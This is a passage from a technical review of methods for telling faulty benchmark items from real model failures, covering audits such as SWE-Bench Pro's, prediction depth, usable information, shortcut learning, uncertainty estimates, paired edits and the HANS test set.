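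OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The best models passed 80.3% of all the benchmark's tasks, but only about 70% are sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. Some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions.

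Faulty items can raise a score as well as lower it, but an audit that starts from failures will mostly find those that lower it. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would miss a faulty question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key.

### Faulty items and real blind spots

Some failures by strong systems are real, so discarding the questions they fail would hide those failures, although it could save a developer a lot of work. For example, the photograph of the landbird at the lake can have negative discrimination even though its label is correct.

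AIR-Bench contains a similar case. One prompt tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype by asking for a story about a scheming South Asian entrepreneur, and it uses "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better. Truong and colleagues classify the prompt as ambiguous. But a model that understood the slang and wrote the stereotype arguably failed the safety test, and deleting the prompt would hide that failure.

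Sound questions can also be negatively related when they require different skills. If each system has several abilities and $v_i$ lists how much question $i$ depends on each, the covariance between the results on questions $i$ and $k$ has approximately the same sign as

$$v_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,v_k$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the abilities vary together across systems. If systems that are good at algebra tend to be bad at reading tables, an algebra question and a table question can have a negative covariance with nothing wrong with either.

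Reviewers should use a statistic only to choose which questions to read, not which to remove. Vendrow and colleagues kept any question that was clear and had a correct answer, however many models failed it. In one question they kept, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. A rule that removed every question most models failed would have removed this one, which people can answer easily.

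Reviewers should form their own view of an item before they see what the models answered, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-Bench Pro. Otherwise a mistake that all the models share could end up in the corrected key. Reviewers also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with another team's on 100 MMLU questions and found one where the other team's expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

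Some corrections are debatable even among experts. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how often a language model should accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who had measured the acceptance rate might defend the original. It is safer to keep disputed items in a separate set, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 uncertain items, and to report scores with and without them.

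A developer can also test a suspected blind spot on new questions of the same form. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when asked how many buses a school needed, correctly worked out 737 and then rounded it up to 738. They wrote a program to generate similar problems and calculate the answers. When the answer was a prime number, the model made the same rounding error 20% of the time. A mistake in the original answer key could not explain these new errors.

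## Signals from a single model: learning order and uncertainty

A developer who has checked the answer key may still have no results from other systems or from people to compare with the system's own. If the system is a neural network, the developer can examine how easily it learned different examples during training and how uncertain its output is for a new input.

### Prediction depth

A neural network processes a photograph in layers, each of which turns the output of the layer before it into a new list of numbers. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. They call this number the prediction depth and find it in three steps:

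1. After each layer, compare the photograph's numbers with those of the training photographs at the same layer, and pick out the 30 most similar.
2. Note the most common label among those 30.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final answer and never changes again.

If $c_i(x)$ is the most common label among the neighbours of photograph $x$ after layer $i$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's final answer, then

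$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : c_i(x)=\hat{y}(x)\ \text{for every}\ i \ge \ell\}$$

Suppose a five-layer network labels a photograph "bird". The photograph's nearest neighbours are mostly airplanes after layer 1, birds after layer 2, airplanes again after layer 3, and birds after layers 4 and 5. Its prediction depth is 4, because its neighbours are mostly birds from that layer onward. If they had been mostly birds in the raw pixels and after every layer, the depth would be 0.

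Networks usually learn low-depth photographs early in training and get them right more often. Separately trained networks also agree more about them. In CIFAR-10, photographs with a lower depth generally needed a larger change to their pixels before the network's answer changed (the correlation was −0.69), so a high depth is also a weak hint that a brittle feature may be involved. A developer can calculate the depth of a new photograph without knowing the right answer or running any other system.

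### Usable information

For text, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure difficulty by how much the input helps a particular kind of model to predict the label. They train the model twice, once normally and once with every input left blank. The second copy can learn only how common each label is. For an input $x$ with the label $y$, the pointwise usable information is

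$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g'[x](y)$ is the probability that the normally trained model gives to the label, and $g[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability from the copy that was trained on blank inputs. If there are three equally common labels, the copy gives each a probability of 1/3. If the normally trained model gives the label a probability of 0.9, it gains 1.43 bits. If it gives the label only 0.05, it gets −2.74 bits and would have done better to ignore the input. That can happen because the example is hard or because its label is wrong. One of the ten lowest-scoring sentences in a test of grammar was "Cynthia chewed." The answer key marks it as ungrammatical, but Ethayarajh and colleagues think it may be fine.

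Averaging the measure over a dataset gives the dataset's usable information for that kind of model. Encrypting the text would preserve all its information but reduce the usable information, because an ordinary language model could no longer use the text. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the measure to models that learn from examples in a prompt.

The measure can also expose spurious cues, because a developer can calculate it for one part of the input. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs gave the language model BERT about 1.19 bits on average, and the second sentence alone gave it 0.57 bits, even though the task requires both sentences. BERT must have been using habits of the people who wrote the sentences. In a collection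 of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full posts contained 0.72 bits, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words accounted for 0.49 of them. *Data Checklist* (2024) builds on this approach to create standard tests for datasets.

### When low difficulty is a warning

A low prediction depth looks like good news, but an easy cue can also cause it. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that a spurious cue does harm when it is easier to learn than the core feature. If a network finds the cue harder, it learns the core feature and ignores the cue. They express this by comparing the difficulty $\Psi$ of predicting the label $y$ from the input $X$ before and after breaking the link between the cue $s$ and the label. The cue is harmful to a given model if

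$$\Psi(X,y) < \Psi(X,y \mid \mathrm{do}(s))$$

where $\mathrm{do}(s)$ means that the experimenter sets the cue independently of the label. The same cue can harm one model and leave another unaffected. For example, a white patch whose position reveals the label is useless to a network that ignores position.

Murali and colleagues tested the idea on "dominoes", images made by placing one picture above another. The bottom picture was the core feature and the top one was the cue. In one set, the network had to tell coats from dresses. Every coat had one kind of picture above it and every dress had another, so the cue predicted the label perfectly during training. After training, the researchers blanked out the top half to see whether the network could classify the bottom half alone. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over four runs, with the mean prediction depth of each kind of picture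 in brackets.

| Core feature | Cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy with the cue blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.12 | 98.95 |
| Clothing (3.9) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.95 | 50.75 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.91 | 98.30 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.97 | 50.48 |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.74 | 99.50 |
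| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 99.97 | 68.78 |

Guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, so the networks that had an easy digit above the clothing had learned almost nothing about clothes. Their accuracy on ordinary test images didn't reveal this, since it was slightly higher than that of the sound networks. The unfamiliar look of half-blank images can't explain the drop, because the networks with a CIFAR-10 cue lost little accuracy on them.

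In the last row, the cue was only slightly easier than the core feature. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Murali and colleagues found that the network's random starting point affected which of the two features it learned.

A developer can plot how many images have each prediction depth and look for a peak in the first few layers. Murali and colleagues found such a peak in a pneumonia detector with 121 layers. Most of its images of sick patients came from one collection and most of its images of healthy patients from another, and heat maps showed that its early layers responded to areas outside the lungs. Another network detected collapsed lungs, and many of the sick patients had already received a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the network scored 0.94 when the sick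 patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. The peaks in the early layers were already visible after the network's first pass through the training data, long before anyone would normally test it on patients without drains.

An early peak suggests a shortcut only when the task should be hard, as detecting a collapsed lung is for radiologists. Easy tasks can produce an early peak too, since MNIST digits have a low depth even without an added cue. The developer therefore still needs an independent estimate of the task's difficulty, such as human performance.

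### Cues that are not much easier than the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) show in *Complexity Matters* that a network does not always learn the cue before the core feature, although the search for early peaks assumes that it does. They used artificial data in which each input was a list of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature was the product of ten of the numbers and the cue was the product of four others. The network learned the cue before it made much progress on the core feature. In another version, both features were "staircases", sums such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ that start with a simple term and add harder ones. The network then learned parts of both features at the same time.

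Several methods for removing shortcuts depend on the order of learning. They stop training early, assume that the network has learned only the cue, treat its mistakes as the exceptions where the cue is misleading, and give those examples more weight. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the chosen examples matched the real exceptions, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On the staircases and on a harder set of dominoes, the match never reached 0.5, and giving the chosen examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the exceptions. A search for early peaks would probably have trouble with these cues too, because it would not separate them from the core feature.

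Qiu and colleagues also found that a cue almost as complex as the core feature can do harm, by slowing down the learning of the core feature. Let $\lambda$ be the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the core feature. Once the network has made the best possible use of the cue, the remaining pressure to learn the core feature is

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

times what it would be without the cue. If the cue agrees 90% of the time, the pressure falls to 36%. If it agrees 99% of the time, the pressure falls to about 4%. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even then, but with limited data, slower learning led to worse results. A strong cue also remained in the network after it had learned the core feature.

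Network size also affects how much a model relies on a spurious cue. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained networks of various sizes on artificial data. Larger networks relied less on the cue when the core feature was complicated but always determined the label. They relied more on it when the classes overlapped, so that the core feature could not always predict the label, especially if the cue and label disagreed in few training examples. A larger model may therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut if the core feature is merely hard to learn, but increase it if the inputs are ambiguous.

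### Complex, rare and mislabelled examples

Examples can be slow to learn for different reasons. Baldock and colleagues distinguish some of these reasons by measuring each photograph's prediction depth twice, once in networks that trained on it and once in networks that did not. They trained 250 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, so every photograph was left out of some networks' training data. The table uses their examples from the class "bird".

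| | Low depth when in the training data | High depth when in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Low depth when left out** | Easy, such as small garden birds | Looks like another class, such as birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
| **High depth when left out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given, such as ostriches | Ambiguous, such as unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

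For photographs that were ambiguous unless the label was given, the networks' early layers often indicated the right class, and later layers moved away from it. On the 100 clearest cases, the full network was right 25% of the time, while the nearest neighbours after the fourth layer gave the right label 98% of the time. This has limited use for new photographs, because picking out such cases requires networks that have trained on them with their labels, which a developer doesn't have.

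The top right cell mixes photographs that have the right label but a misleading background, such as a bird against the sky, with photographs that have the wrong label. The bottom right cell mixes rare examples with unclear ones, although more data would help only with the rare ones.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, look at what a network forgets instead. They divide the training data at random into two halves, A and B, and proceed as follows:

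1. Train a network on A until it gets every example right.
2. Continue training the same network on B alone.
3. After each pass through B, check which examples from A the network still classifies as labelled.

The forgetting time of example $i$ is the first pass after which the network never again gives its label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{SSFT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq y_i\ \text{for every}\ t \ge t^*\}$$

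Here $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the network's answer after pass $t$. Suppose A contains a photograph of a cat with the label "dog". The network can learn this label only by memorising it as an exception. B contains many ordinary cats with the correct label, and training on them soon pushes the answer back to "cat". A rare example, such as the only hairless cat in the data, has no close relatives in B, so nothing there contradicts its label and the network forgets it slowly. Complex examples belong to groups that are hard to learn but well represented, so B contains similar examples that support their labels, and the network retains them.

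Maini and colleagues tested this by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10. Forgetting time scored 0.94 at identifying the wrong labels, while learning time, the pass after which the network always gets an example right, scored 0.74. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, forgetting time scored 0.87, while the number of passes in which the network got the example right during ordinary training scored 0.90. This contradicts their claim that forgetting time was better than the alternatives on all five of their datasets. A combination of learning and forgetting times was at least as good as every other measure on all five.

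The evidence for separating rare examples from complex ones is weaker. In artificial data, the network forgot the rare examples slowly and never forgot the complex ones. But when Maini and colleagues made some kinds of image rare in CIFAR-100, forgetting time was almost unrelated to rarity, while learning time was clearly related to it. The method also depends on the size of the training steps, because a network trained in very small steps can learn B without forgetting anything in A.

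Early forgetting can also reveal a shortcut. A network trained on horses and airplanes quickly forgot horses against a blue sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. Their labels were correct, but the network learned from B to associate blue backgrounds with airplanes. Someone has to look at the forgotten photographs to tell whether the label is wrong or the cue is misleading.

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compares 13 measures of how hard training examples are. It takes clean data, mostly MNIST and CIFAR-10, and makes some examples hard in eight ways, which fall into three groups: wrong labels, outliers (images altered by noise or replaced with images from another collection), and atypical but valid examples, such as images with the object partly out of frame. It then tests whether each measure can find the changed examples.

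Random wrong labels and images from another collection were the easiest to find. Plausible wrong labels, such as a car labelled "truck", and atypical images were much harder. Measures that follow the network's confidence in the label during training were the best general choice. Measures based on the size of the updates that an example causes worked well when hard examples were scarce but fell behind the others when there were more. Measures that compare an example with others were better at finding altered inputs than wrong labels, although one of them, Prototypicality, was very good at finding plausible wrong labels. All the measures became less reliable as the share of hard examples grew, because those examples no longer stood out.

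A developer can't tell from a high score on any of these measures why an example is hard. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could evaluate the measures only because they knew which kind of hardness they had added. They left out second-split forgetting and pointwise usable information because both need extra training, so their comparison doesn't show whether forgetting time is better. They also didn't include examples with a misleading cue.

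Most of these measures describe training examples, while a developer wants to explain a failure on a test case. The developer can connect the two by finding the training examples most similar to the failed case, as Vasudevan and colleagues did for the hammer that their classifier labeled a shovel. If the network forgot several of those examples quickly, it makes sense to check them for wrong labels and misleading backgrounds. If it learned them late and there are only a few, the failed case probably belongs to a rare group.

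### Uncertainty about ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Once a network is in use, new inputs arrive without labels, but the network's uncertainty about them can still help diagnose failures. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data cannot remove. A picture of a shirt given to a digit classifier causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data and falls when the developer adds some.

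A network's stated probabilities do not separate the two. The usual summary of those probabilities is their entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. It is 0 bits when the network is certain of one class and 1 bit when it divides its confidence equally between two. A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several networks and average their probabilities. If $p_m$ is the answer of network $m$ out of $M$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average, then

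$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four networks classify a digit. If each gives "1" and "7" a probability of 50%, the entropy of their averaged prediction is 1 bit, all of it from the individual networks. If two give "1" a probability of 100% and the other two give "7" a probability of 100%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement.

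### Clear, ambiguous and foreign images

Training and running several networks is expensive. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed a method that needs only one. It uses entropy for ambiguity and a separate measurement for unfamiliarity:

1. Train a classifier with a constraint, explained below, on how its layers transform the input.
2. Run the training images through it and record the numbers it computes just before its answer. For each class, fit a bell-shaped distribution to these numbers.
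3. For a new image, compute the same numbers $z$ and find how densely the training data fill that region, $q(z)=\sum_y q(y)\,q(z\mid y)$, where $q(y)$ is the share of class $y$ and $q(z\mid y)$ is the distribution for that class.
4. If the density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar. If it is high, use the entropy of the network's answer to judge whether the image is ambiguous.

The constraint is necessary because an ordinary network may give a shirt nearly the same internal numbers as a digit. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse. To prevent it, they keep distances between internal numbers $f(x)$ roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

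$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2) \le d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower limit $K_L$ stops different inputs from becoming indistinguishable, and the upper limit $K_U$ stops small changes in the input from having too large an effect.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the ordinary ones. As *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains, a generative network makes each ambiguous digit by blending its internal descriptions of two real digits. They trained the classifier on the clear and ambiguous digits together. For foreign images, they used the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, which the classifier had never seen.

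| | Entropy of the answer | Density of the training data | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | Low | High | Neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar |
| Ambiguous digit | High | High | Ambiguous |
| Clothing | Anything from low to high | Low | Unfamiliar |

Neither measurement is enough alone. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it could take almost any value on clothing, and separately trained networks could give very different entropies for the same picture. Density separated the clothing from the digits but not the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. Two networks without the constraint failed to separate even the clothing from the digits. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained the classifier on larger shares of the data, density rose while entropy stayed about the same, as expected if more data reduces only unfamiliarity.

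The method also worked on small photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognise that photographs of house numbers were unlike its training data. Density scored 0.979 on the usual scale, compared with 0.944 for the entropy of an ordinary network and 0.977 for a group of five networks.

A density check might also have shown that the difficulty ratings Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' digit estimator gave to clothing were unreliable.

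### Why the two estimates are hard to separate

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on larger and more varied images. Twelve of them can split uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, as the group of networks above does. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve. An image that scored high on one part usually scored high on the other, so a developer could learn little from comparing the two parts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

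Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and therefore less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues, who divided the uncertainty in a related way, estimated that this effect could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. The rest seems to come from the methods.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which is not one of the twelve, also did poorly. The foreign images in this test were ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, which lowered a classifier's accuracy by 27%. The method scored 0.675 at telling them from undamaged photographs, the worst result of all. This is consistent with its success on clothing, because a shirt differs from a digit far more than a slightly blurred photograph of a dog differs from a clear one. Deployed systems more typically encounter the subtler kind of shift.

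The best method on the damaged photographs measures how far the model's internal representation of an image lies from the centre of each class. It was the only method trained on the same kinds of damage at the same strength, which gave it an advantage. That advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues increased the damage by one level, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't count on it.

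Ambiguity was also hard to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's estimates with how much human labellers disagreed about the photographs, and almost all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. The distance-based method was again an exception, with estimates unrelated to human disagreement. This makes it useful alongside an ordinary network's uncertainty estimate. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, so using two separate methods seems more promising than dividing one estimate into parts. But a low correlation shows only that the two estimates differ, and each must still accurately measure what it is meant to measure.

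### Confident shortcuts

Even perfectly separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones would miss many shortcuts, because a network that relies on a strong cue is usually confident. Murali and colleagues trained a group of simple classifiers on Japanese characters and measured their average entropy, which is 0 when they are completely certain. The entropy was 1.04 on the ordinary characters but fell to 0.107 when they added a white patch whose position revealed the class. For comparison, it was 0.491 on MNIST digits. In a separate experiment, a deep network that had learned to use the same patch classified only about 8% of the characters correctly without it, slightly worse than guessing among the ten classes.

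A classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water would probably mistake a landbird at a lake for a waterbird. The entropy would be low because the water strongly suggests a waterbird, and the density would be high because the classifier was trained on many images of birds in front of water. Both measurements would therefore indicate a clear, familiar image, despite the wrong answer.

Disagreement within a group of networks could expose the shortcut if some of the networks had learned the core feature. This seems to have happened in the dominoes experiment when the digits were almost as easy to learn as the patch, since separate runs learned different features. With an MNIST cue above the clothing, all the runs scored close to chance once the cue was removed. A group of those networks would have agreed on the wrong answer whenever the digit and the clothing indicated different classes.

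## Changing the input or the training to expose shortcuts and brittle features

If a classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because of the lake behind it, replacing the lake with a forest should correct the answer, but it should make no difference if the bird is hard to make out. An experiment like this can distinguish causes that look the same in a table of results or in a network's uncertainty. The developer changes one suspected cause, keeps the instance as hard as before, and checks whether the answer changes. A developer can also change the training, by giving the model a little new data and seeing which failures disappear.

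### Paired edits

In a paired edit, the developer makes two versions of an item and compares the system's answers. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues did this with Wikipedia tables in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (2021). A language model had to decide whether a statement followed from a table, contradicted it or did neither. One table gives 29 March 1979 as an album's release date, so it contradicts the statement that the album came out at the end of 1979. Changing "end" to "start" changes the right answer.

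Edits that kept the right answer the same hardly affected the model's accuracy. Edits that reversed the answer lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on test tables and 61 points on tables from the training data, averaged over this model and another that saw only the statements. Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a model that ignores the edited words will pass every edit that keeps the answer the same, and will look robust unless it is also tested on edits that reverse the answer.

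Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, added a control to this design. They asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether a particular object was present. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a keyboard. The researchers erase the keyboard with editing software and ask whether there is a keyboard. The rest of the desk suggests that there is. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent, such as a giraffe, in the same edited picture. The model's reliance on the cue is

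$$R = \Pr[\text{wrong after misleading edit}] - \Pr[\text{wrong after control}]$$

If a model reports a keyboard in 30% of the edited pictures and a giraffe in 4%, its reliance is the difference, 0.26. Any damage the software does to the picture affects both rates, so subtracting should mostly cancel it out.

Reliance on shortcuts, as measured with edited pictures, also predicted failures on real ones. Mohammad and Younis pasted the name of an absent object onto photographs. As a control, they pasted the name of the object actually shown. Models that relied more on the pasted word also tended to be misled more by handwritten stickers in real photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.76 over 30 models and 0.93 over nine that the researchers had not used to design the measure. Reliance on the scene predicted which of 18 models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, with a correlation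 of 0.78. It predicted less well on web images that other researchers had collected because they mislead models, where a model's general tendency to answer yes was a better predictor.

The misled models were usually confident. When a pasted sentence denied that a visible object was there, their average confidence was 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. A developer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of these errors.

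### Showing the model only part of the input

A developer can also remove a part of the input that the task requires. If accuracy stays well above chance, something in the remaining part must predict the answer. Researchers have often done this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018 two teams found that classifiers could do much better than chance on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, without seeing the first sentence. Words such as "not" were a strong sign of contradiction, because the people who wrote the pairs often used them to contradict the first sentence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) repeated the test with a simple word-counting classifier, which got 54.3% right, compared with 33% for guessing.

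They then looked at eight large language models. They deleted all the nouns from each pair and calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{edited}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $c$ is the score from guessing. For example, RoBERTa, an older model, scored 88% on the clean pairs and kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, so it still scored about 73% without any nouns. Excluding one language model that reasons before it answers, the systems all kept 36 to 72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset of sentences written to fool strong models.

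The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been on the web for years, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote some of the pairs in the style of MNLI and others without its best-known cues, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", the order reversed in all seven models tested. They kept 42 to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74% on the others. Memorisation can't explain either result. The two kinds of pair also differed in other ways, such as length, but length would not easily explain the reversal.

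These results show that a cue is enough to answer many MNLI questions, but not that a model uses the cue when it has the full input. The models got 93 to 98% of the complete cue-free pairs right, so they can also do the task without the cue.

A model may also answer from knowledge it gained in training. BioASQ is a collection of biomedical questions, each with passages that contain the evidence. Without the passages, models kept 64 to 89% of their advantage on the yes/no questions. But a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording probably contained no useful cue. The models most likely used biology from their training. This makes BioASQ a poor test of whether a model uses the evidence, though relying on prior knowledge isn't a defect.

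The same test works on questions about images, with the images removed. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, without the images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on one multiple-choice task whose layout never changed, while removing the images from other tasks lowered models' scores by up to 60 points. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it asked the question without mentioning the missing image. A developer who tests only with the first kind of prompt may therefore underestimate how much the remaining cues help the model.

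Repeating a test helps show whether a model passed by using cues or by luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model that was not shown the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 of them all three times. If 77 of the tasks had two possible answers and the model guessed at random, it would pass about 67 of them at least once and about 10 every time. The 67 successes are therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

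### HANS

A developer who suspects that a model is using a particular rule can test this most directly with items on which that rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI compared words instead of meanings. They built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to test for three versions of this rule.

| Suspected rule | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
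|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The words appear together in the same order | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The words form a complete phrase or clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. The four models tested almost always answered that the second sentence followed. Their accuracy was nearly perfect where the rule worked but mostly below 10% where it failed, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, got 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

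MNLI did little to train the models out of the word-overlap rule, since 2,158 of its examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could classify them correctly with another simple rule. Earlier tests of grammar suggested that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the necessary information but had not learned to use it for this task.

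Chance also affects which shortcuts a model learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the random settings. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who tests one copy can't assume that another will have the same shortcut.

Newer models still have this problem if developers train them in the same way. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained a LLaMA and a Qwen model on a small part of MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, they scored 39.2% and 45.1%, and a remedy raised these scores only to 47.5% and 50.3%. Models without such training can do better when the prompt includes examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing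 NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its model scored 51.6% on HANS as a whole with no examples and 73.2% with several. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. The sign of the shortcut is a large difference in scores between the two halves of the test. An overall score near 50% is not enough to show it, because a model that answers at random gets that score too.

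A developer can also look for such items in an existing test. JustLogic is a logic benchmark in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Statements whose content never appears in the paragraph are always uncertain, and *JustLogic* (2025) reports that a rule based on this scored 71.8% without using any logic. Rescoring the models on items where the rule doesn't help increased GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B from 24.2 to 34.1 points, so the weaker model had benefited more from the flaw.

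### When the edit makes the item harder

An edited item may be harder than the original, which could cause extra errors even if the model isn't using a shortcut. HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. But they did about equally well on HANS whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%). Greater difficulty should cause errors on both halves of the test, so it can't explain why the models were nearly perfect on one half and nearly always wrong on the other. Faulty items are also an unlikely explanation, because three linguists who had never seen HANS scored 97%.

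McCoy and colleagues also tried to keep unfamiliar language out of the test by using only verbs that occur in MNLI at least 50 times in each sentence pattern the test requires.

An edit can leave traces that disturb a machine but not a person, such as a faint smudge where an object used to be. In that case, human accuracy is not a sufficient control, and the developer needs a similar edit that leaves the cue alone, which Mohammad and Younis call a placebo edit. On the two models they checked, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. In the dominoes experiment, the networks with a harder cue served the same purpose.

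Edits can also push a model towards one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the pairs on three benchmarks. They corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest. By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its advantage on MNLI, but after the correction it kept 49%, so about a third of its apparent loss came from the shift towards one answer.

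The objection does not apply to tests that hide part of the input. These tests deliberately make the item harder, often impossible for a person, and the informative result is success rather than failure. The harder the remaining input is for people, the more strongly a model's correct answers suggest that it has another way of answering.

### Heatmaps and generated counterexamples

All these tests require the developer to suspect a cue first. A heatmap can suggest one by marking the parts of an image that seem to have most affected the model's answer. Heatmaps highlighted the copyright watermark on the horse pictures and the areas outside the lungs in the X-rays. But highlighting the watermark does not show that the answer would change without it, so the developer still has to remove it and check.

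Heatmaps may also fail to reveal that a classifier depends on size, position or colour, and they cannot highlight something that is absent (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*). One of the paper's datasets contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles, the structures in an ovary that hold the egg cells. A classifier has to tell resting follicles from growing ones. Biologists do this by looking at the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually bigger, so size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images. A heatmap would probably mark the follicle whether the classifier was using the cell layers or the size.

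Bender and colleagues instead generate images that show what would change the classifier's answer:

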